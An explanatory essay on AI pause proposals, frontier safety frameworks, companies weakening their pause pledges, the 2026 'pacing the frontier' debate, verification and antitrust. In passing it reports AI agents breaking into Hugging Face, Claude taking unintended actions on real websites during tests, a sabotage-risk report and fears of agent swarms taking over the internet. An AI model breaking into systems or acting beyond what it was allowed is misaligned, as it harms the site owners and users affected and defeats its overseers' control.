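AI companies can have proposals ready too. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought the opportunity for AI policy was "wide open", and feared that passing a weak law would close it. Companies can afford more lawyers and lobbyists than the groups behind the statements, so they may be better placed to use the next crisis.

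Governments have also been selective, repeatedly adopting testing, reporting and voluntary audits, which let development continue, but not moratoriums or prohibitions. A worse incident might change that. The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement at least added a halt to the list of options, but neither explained how a government would verify it or persuade a rival country to join.

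## Have AI companies changed their own conduct?

AI companies can stop a training run, delay a release or spend more on safety without a law or a treaty. Since 2023 the leading developers have written policies for dangerous models and added some real safeguards, but several have since weakened their promises to pause. When developers held back in 2026, they were mostly reacting to what their own models had done or could do.

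### Six months without a pause

The signers of the March 2023 letter wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until at least late September. No leading developer agreed.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a podcast that there was no effective way to pause without governments. When the hosts asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers, he answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). A developer in an assurance game would reason the same way if it expected its rivals to race. In May, Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". Google launched Gemini that December and said that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. So during the months named in the letter, Google was training the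 kind of system that the signers wanted nobody to train.

OpenAI's behaviour is easier to mistake for a pause. In April 2023, three weeks after the letter, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that an earlier draft of it had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, and Gizmodo reports that he called the letter "sort of silly" for that reason. In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, and in June he said the company was "nowhere close to it", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

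These remarks are not evidence that OpenAI complied, because Altman was describing the company's existing plans to show that the signers were misinformed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that the company had also waited six months between training that model and releasing it, so long gaps were part of its schedule before anyone asked for one. The plans may also have had a technical reason, since Meyer (2023) reported that April, in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, that Altman thought the era of giant models was over. To comply, OpenAI would have had to postpone a training run that it would otherwise have started, and nothing on record suggests that it did.

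OpenAI also kept making its systems more capable. Altman told the MIT audience that the company was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", which probably meant plugins that let the model search the web and run code. Work on GPT-5 seems to have started during the six months. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* relays a Wall Street Journal report from December 2024 that the model had been in the works for more than 18 months, which means work began by June 2023. That work could have been early design, in which case Altman's statements were accurate. He confirmed in November 2023 that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023).

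OpenAI abandoned one model, Arrakis, by the middle of 2023. The company had hoped it would make ChatGPT cheaper to run, but dropped it because it did not perform well enough, Fortune (2023) reports. An outsider who counted cancelled projects without checking the reasons could have mistakenly attributed this cancellation to the letter.

Other developers had less to stop. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, quotes an Anthropic spokesman who found it "helpful" that people were debating safety but promised nothing. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Amazon agreed in September to invest up to $4 billion in the company, according to Gizmodo (2023). Meta also released Llama 2 in July. Both models were generally weaker than GPT-4, so the two companies could race to catch up without going against the signers' request.

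Fortune (2023) reports that Elon Musk incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, the same month he signed the letter, and later bought thousands of Nvidia processors for it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety became an adviser to the company.

The letter therefore made little or no difference to training in the six months it covered. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (September 2023) concluded that the organisers had failed to secure a pause, though they might be winning a longer fight over public opinion. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter had done damage. He accused its authors of "virtue signaling" and thought they had lost credibility with developers, whose cooperation they needed. But Pichai's objection suggests that a more tactful letter would have failed too, because it would have given Google no more assurance about its rivals.

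### How a frontier safety framework works

On 19 September 2023, three days before the six months ended, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

A framework starts with a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer tests whether a model has reached the threshold, for example by checking whether it can answer questions that an amateur would get stuck on. If the model has reached the threshold, or the developer cannot rule that out, the developer has to introduce the safeguards it has promised. The safeguards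 for this threshold include filters for dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

The original version of Anthropic's framework required the company to pause if it could not introduce the safeguards in time, which amounts to a conditional moratorium. The pause letter called for laboratories to stop on a particular date, whereas a company with a framework can continue as long as its safeguards keep up with its models, and may never have to stop. This is a much smaller burden on the company. There is also a safety argument for it, because a halt should do more good when models are dangerous than when they are just new.

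OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic did. But some companies ignored the promise they had made in Seoul. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had both made that promise, yet in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were still urging both to publish a full framework. Neither had faced a penalty for missing the deadline.

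### Did public concern produce the frameworks?

Public concern probably did more to spread the frameworks than to inspire the first one. Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted to make safeguards a condition of launching new models, encourage rivals to do the same, and gather evidence that might persuade governments to act. It does not mention the open letters. The pause letter had publicized the idea of common rules, but Anthropic's founders were worried about AI safety long before it.

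Governments then put pressure on other developers. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven companies to test their models before release, and British ministers asked companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit that autumn. The Seoul promises came out of the next summit. Axios credits the pause letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI, which may have encouraged governments to make these requests. ChatGPT's popularity gave them another reason to do so.

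Like the biologists at Asilomar, companies also had an interest in writing their own rules. A company with a published framework can argue that it does not need strict regulation. Governments have since made part of this practice law, for example through California's SB 53, so a large developer can no longer abandon published frameworks altogether.

### What the frameworks changed

The clearest change to a product came in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the safeguards it had promised for models that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It built classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the model. Anthropic says it developed them to comply with its policy, and that some other companies now use similar ones. This is a company's account of its own success, but outsiders can test whether the classifiers work. Anthropic spent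 money and engineering time on the safeguards, though it describes the amount as reasonable.

Anthropic complied less fully with the testing rules. In October 2024 it listed several shortfalls on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which can make the model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

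Safety spending is harder to assess because developers publish few figures that outsiders can compare. In July 2023, five weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI made one of the few promises that included a number. It pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received the promised share. The timing makes a connection between the statement and the pledge plausible, but the pledge changed OpenAI's use of computing power only briefly, if at all.

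### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, and this third version no longer contains that commitment.

Anthropic's main stated reason is competition. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

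Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a quick test does not prove that a model would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. It introduced the safeguards anyway, but would have struggled to persuade rivals and governments to do the same with such uncertain evidence.

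The later safeguards would have been much harder to introduce than the first ones. Anthropic cites a RAND report, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2023 Anthropic hoped governments would be ready to help by the time its models became that dangerous. It now describes the political climate as "anti-regulatory".

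In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its existing safeguards, publish nonbinding safety goals and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, although the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also ask for a review.

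Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its firmest promises therefore apply to the situations in which it would lose the least by pausing.

### Was the old promise worth keeping?

The promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that even the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. From 2024, it could do so whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic still gave the impression that the promise was binding, and did not correct people who thought it was.

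Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive. They argue that if Anthropic had left the promise in place, it might have fallen behind by honouring it, while using the exception would have given it a reason to play down the risk of each new model. They think it was better for Anthropic to admit that it would probably not pause and to publish more about the dangers.

Their argument is reasonable if Anthropic was never going to pause, but dropping the promise loses one of its main benefits. A company that stops selling its best model sends governments and rivals a signal that is very hard to fake. Williams and Freund accept that a report describing an unacceptable risk would not have the same effect if the company carried on anyway. They also worry that other developers will copy the retreat but not the reports.

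Anthropic wrote in its policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals press on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew its promise to pause before finding out what it would lose by keeping it. In the same month, the company kept its limits on military use despite the threat to its government business. Its executives were evidently willing to lose money to keep some commitments, but they did not treat a unilateral pause as one of them.

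Anthropic made another change at an awkward time. Its old policy required a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not avoid the subject. But a threshold provides little protection if a company can raise it as its models get close.

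### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to stated danger limits. Some of the companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

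No company scored higher than a C+. The table combines the overall grades from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary with the list of companies that answered its questionnaire, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the questionnaire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
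| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

The five companies that answered took the top five places. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to reply, but replying also gave the reviewers evidence they could not find elsewhere. The grades therefore partly reflect how much a company discloses. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, so a small change, such as OpenAI's fall from C+ to C, may not mean much.

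The institute is not a neutral judge because it has campaigned on the subject, as have several of the reviewers. These reviewers include Stuart Russell; David Krueger, who initiated the extinction statement; and Sneha Revanur, who runs a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation. A panel that expected less danger might have given higher grades, especially for existential safety, where no company got more than a D+.

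The finding about pause pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one. Williams and Freund, who were more sympathetic to Anthropic, agreed that it had dropped its commitment. Russell went further and said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates Anthropic's position, because its policy allows it to release a model after reporting a high risk but does not commit it to doing so.

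Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models. It argued that those customers can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone would be risky. This is a fair defence of open models, but it doesn't explain why Mistral did not publish the framework it had promised in Seoul. Anthropic's main defence is the one it gave in February, that no company can make AI safe by acting alone.

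Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and cited the growing number that take part. But answering a questionnaire takes little effort, and more companies' grades fell than rose between the two editions.

### Holding back in 2026

Developers sometimes restrained themselves even though they had weakened their written promises. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic gave up sales in the meantime, and software companies had time to repair some of the flaws the model had found.

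No accident had forced Anthropic to do this, and neither the law nor its own framework required it. Williams and Freund note that the framework's February rewrite had removed all references to cyberattacks, which had never been a formal category. Anthropic's executives evidently thought the model was dangerous, so this is the best example of a belief about risk changing what a developer did. But the belief came from testing a particular model rather than from other experts' signatures.

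Commercial motives could also explain Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. If criminals had used the model to break into banks or hospitals, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits, lost customers and provoked the government. The limited release also let it advertise both the model's power and its own caution. Developers had also held models back before the statements of 2023. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months because it feared misuse.

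A delayed release does not necessarily slow AI development, because the developer can use the model in its own research before releasing it. Axios reports that by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Holding back Mythos reduced the immediate danger to computer systems, but it did not amount to pacing AI development.

OpenAI's pause in training that summer, after the Hugging Face breach, came closer to what the 2023 signers wanted, and it was expensive because it left computers idle. But the breach is by far the best explanation for the pause. A company that did not worry about extinction might have done the same, much as a factory stops its machines after an accident until engineers find the fault.

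Earlier warnings may still have affected how OpenAI interpreted the breach. Altman had signed the extinction statement three years before the breach, and after it he said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Someone who had never heard of loss of control might have treated the episode as an ordinary security failure. It is impossible to tell how much difference the warnings made, and it is unclear how much the pause delayed OpenAI's development.

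In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after reporting that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. The incident again explains the decision, but Anthropic also had legal and political reasons to act quickly because some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The suspension makes testing safer for outsiders but may make it less realistic. It did not require Anthropic to delay a product.

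Each of these decisions concerned a danger that a developer had found in its own systems and could reduce without waiting for other companies. Slowing down the next generation of models is different, because a company would fall behind its competitors to prevent a harm that might never occur. In September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported slower progress, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of them had named a forthcoming model that would be delayed as a result.

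## What stands between agreement and a coordinated slowdown?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. This went slightly further than the September calls for slower progress, which did not name any model that would be delayed. The company heads have tied any larger slowdown to conditions that nobody has yet met: rivals slow down too, China joins or stays behind, outsiders can check that everyone complies, and competition law permits it. Critics suspect that the companies want rules mainly to protect themselves.

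### What the company heads have offered

Anthropic made its first offer on 4 June, when it warned that AI systems might within two years be able to design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis by five Chinese scholars, Anthropic wanted the leading laboratories to build a mechanism for slowing or pausing together. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less.

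Five days later it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had not promised to stop alone, and the Fudan scholars thought even its willingness to join a collective pause was vague.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. He gave two reasons: AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

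1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said the second needed the whole industry and, for some forms of coordination, government support. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

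Dario Amodei's rivals replied to his call to slow down within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to match Amodei's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

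At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous models. It would also make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that on the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI's intelligence relative to people's, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact.

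The table compares what the four men said on those two days. It leaves out the nonbinding White House agreement that all their companies signed in between.

| Company head | What he committed his own company to | What he wants from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Evaluators inside the company; a 14-day wait; a training delay of at least six weeks | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and government power to block models |
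| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Evaluators inside the company; no sale of shares to the public in 2026 | Shared limits on capability, with proof of safeguards before each new level |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | A global pact that humans must always control AI |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nothing specific | The direction Amodei set out in September |

Anthropic announced two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of the month. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at both companies thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule.

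### How much time would this buy?

The proposed wait before staff can use a new model is meant to slow a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. But research would continue during the wait, because staff could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

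Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He expects Anthropic's training delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company is postponing one training run while its other research continues. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it has also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety work. This might slow it a little more.

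These estimates all come from models built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent. They also depend on how much AI speeds up its own development. Still, they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he changed the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

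### Would rivals follow?

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leading company that waited 90 days could lose most of its lead if the others kept going.

The usual answer is a conditional pledge to slow down if named rivals do the same. In the two-developer game, such a pledge removes the worst outcome, slowing down alone, so a developer can offer it without trusting anyone. But if every company pledges to slow down only after the others have started, nobody starts. That is roughly what happened to Anthropic's offer in June.

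A credible pledge would state which companies it covers, what they will do, what condition triggers it and who will check compliance. For example, Anthropic could promise to lengthen its wait from 14 days to 60 on the day OpenAI and Google adopt the same rule, with an outside group reporting whether each company follows it. Rivals would then know exactly what Anthropic would do if they agreed. None of the four men offered anything this specific in September.

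Breaking the pledge would also need to have serious consequences. Google and other developers have dropped or weakened earlier promises without any obvious penalty. A contract or a law would bind them more firmly. Even then, one holdout could release everyone else from the commitment, so it might be better for the pledge to take effect once most of the leading developers had joined.

A company can also begin with a small step and take a larger one if others copy it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators within hours, so rivals sometimes reciprocate. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This may work well for safety measures that researchers like and that cost little, but slowing down could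 reduce the value of the recruits' own shares.

In September, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing themselves without waiting for the government. Anthropic's training delay partly meets that challenge and gives rivals better evidence of restraint than another essay would. Amodei has promised to extend the delay in January if the company's safety work is unfinished, and whether Anthropic does so will be a stronger test.

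### Would China slow down?

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones. If they slowed down more, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. He also says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. By his figures, using up the whole lead would usually gain democracies at most a year, the low end of the year or two he hopes for.

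China's hardware is further behind than its models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. A short American slowdown would not end China's chip shortage. But Axios notes that models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers learned in training) are helping China to close the gap in capabilities.

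Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking an agreement. The restrictions protect the lead that would allow a slowdown without China overtaking. They may also make the Chinese government less willing to accept an agreement, since it could see the offer as an attempt to keep China behind.

Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger without offering to slow down. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The next year, a national standards committee published a framework that listed the risk of AI trying to seize control from humans, and Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline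 could stop an accident from becoming a conflict, but it would not limit either country's training of AI systems.

The Fudan scholars do not speak for their government, but their views suggest how an American offer may look from China. They write that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities, and that a pause could become a rhetorical tool in the rivalry between states. They also find Anthropic's call for a global pause less persuasive because the Financial Times reported that the company had sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations.

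Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead. So he wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China it is serious about slowing down, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 also began with one side's announcement, but it did not last. Lifland's plan would also use up part of the American lead before anyone knew how China would respond.

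### What could inspectors see?

No government would keep to an agreement for long if it suspected the other side of cheating. Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and need huge supplies of electricity and chips. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing.

| Question | From outside | From inside the company |
|---|---|---|
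| How much computing power does the developer have? | A rough estimate from buildings, power supply and chip sales | Close to an exact figure |
| Is it training a new model? | Very hard to tell | Records of the jobs its computers run |
| Has it found a better algorithm? | Hard to tell before a release | Partly, from code, test results and interviews |
| Is it using a new model for research during a waiting period? | Very hard to tell | Usage logs, if they are complete |

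Better algorithms make counting chips less useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's results next year with a sixth of the computing power, so a fixed limit on the size of training runs would soon restrict very little.

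Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model. A pacing agreement with the same threshold could miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

Researchers need computing power to find better algorithms because they test their ideas by running experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Lifland therefore favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, which would slow both the discovery of new algorithms and the training of large models. To enforce the cap, inspectors would need to be inside the companies, where they could distinguish research from work for customers.

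Outsiders with access can learn a lot about an AI company. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave.

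Anthropic has acknowledged that an agreement on AI would be harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks, where civilian evaluators may have no access. American or neutral inspectors would need the Chinese government's permission to work in China.

Inspectors would need to notice cheating early enough for the other side to respond before it had lost much, but they would not have to catch every breach. The seismologists who went to Kazakhstan in 1986 helped solve a similar problem for nuclear tests, which shake the ground for thousands of miles. Algorithmic advances would be harder to detect because they produce no such signal and can be small enough to send by email.

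### Does competition law forbid an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to raise prices, whatever their reasons. In September Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety.

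Six days later, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the conduct. They cite no leaked documents and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to their complaint, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

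The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the conduct was risky, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The plaintiffs' claims are only allegations, and general support for a slower pace falls short of a deal to delay particular products.

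The lawsuit exposes a conflict between making a pledge credible and keeping it legal. A conditional pledge works best when it names the rivals and specifies exactly what each will do, but those details would also make it easier to prove an illegal agreement.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts on whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. A company can already ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which officials state whether they would expect to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

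Another doubted that officials could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case involving the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court rejected that defence. An AI company could face the same difficulty if it argued in court that less competition would make the public safer.

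Other critics think the companies don't need a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose their own structure for safety talks. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing safety test results is presumably much less risky than agreeing on release dates.

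Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle if the government requires the slowdown. If Congress required a 60-day wait, each company would be obeying a statute and would not need its rivals' consent. One of the Chamber's experts recommended this kind of advance regulation. Companies can also act alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, provided they make the decision independently. Antitrust law therefore gives companies a good reason not to negotiate a slowdown in private, but it does not justify doing nothing.

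### Is it regulatory capture?

In October 2023 Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, or bending the rules to favour their companies. Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's plan in November 2026. He argued that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can afford but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot.

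If Sacks is right, we would expect Anthropic to favour rules that cost its smaller rivals more than itself, seek protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws, and avoid giving up anything valuable before the rules take effect. We would also expect it to raise the alarm when doing so is profitable.

Some evidence is consistent with the view that Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism served its commercial interests. The company confidentially filed draft documents for its share offering on 1 June, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion and three days before it made the call. The Fudan scholars suggest that its warning about AI that builds itself also advertised its technical lead. A freeze would have protected that lead from newcomers. Anthropic released new models within days of the call.

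The company sold its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most on record. Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. The shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, but they rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay. Investors evidently did not regard the training delay as a disaster, although one day's trading does not show why they bought.

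Other evidence fits poorly with a self-interested motive. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing a broad federal override of state laws and saying that complying with regulation should not protect companies from liability. A company that wanted regulation to shield it would usually favor both the override and the liability protection. The proposed wait would apply to models that significantly advance the frontier, so it would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI far more than a start-up that adapts a small model. The November essay also came too late to raise the price in the share offering, though it could still benefit the company's existing shareholders.

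Altman's behaviour is hard to explain as capture alone. He had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", but began to support pacing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He also postponed OpenAI's share offering, saying the company had too much safety work to do, though it might also have had financial reasons.

Sacks's argument is strongest against rules that apply to every developer. Lawmakers could answer much of it by exempting small companies, as SB 53 exempts them from its strictest duties. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and a law that covered those would impose the costs Sacks describes. Lawmakers would have to decide how much risk from these models to accept.

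The timing of the share offering does not show whether the concern of Anthropic's executives is sincere, because the same rapid progress would have made the company more valuable and its executives more worried. They could sincerely fear their technology and also like rules that suit them. Even if the company profits from fear of AI, that is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

The executives' financial interest is a reason to give their word less weight and look for evidence elsewhere. The breach at Hugging Face happened regardless of what Anthropic's shares are worth, and Hinton and Bengio were warning of extinction long before the offering. Lawmakers can accept such evidence and still reject Amodei's bill, or pass a stricter one than he wants.
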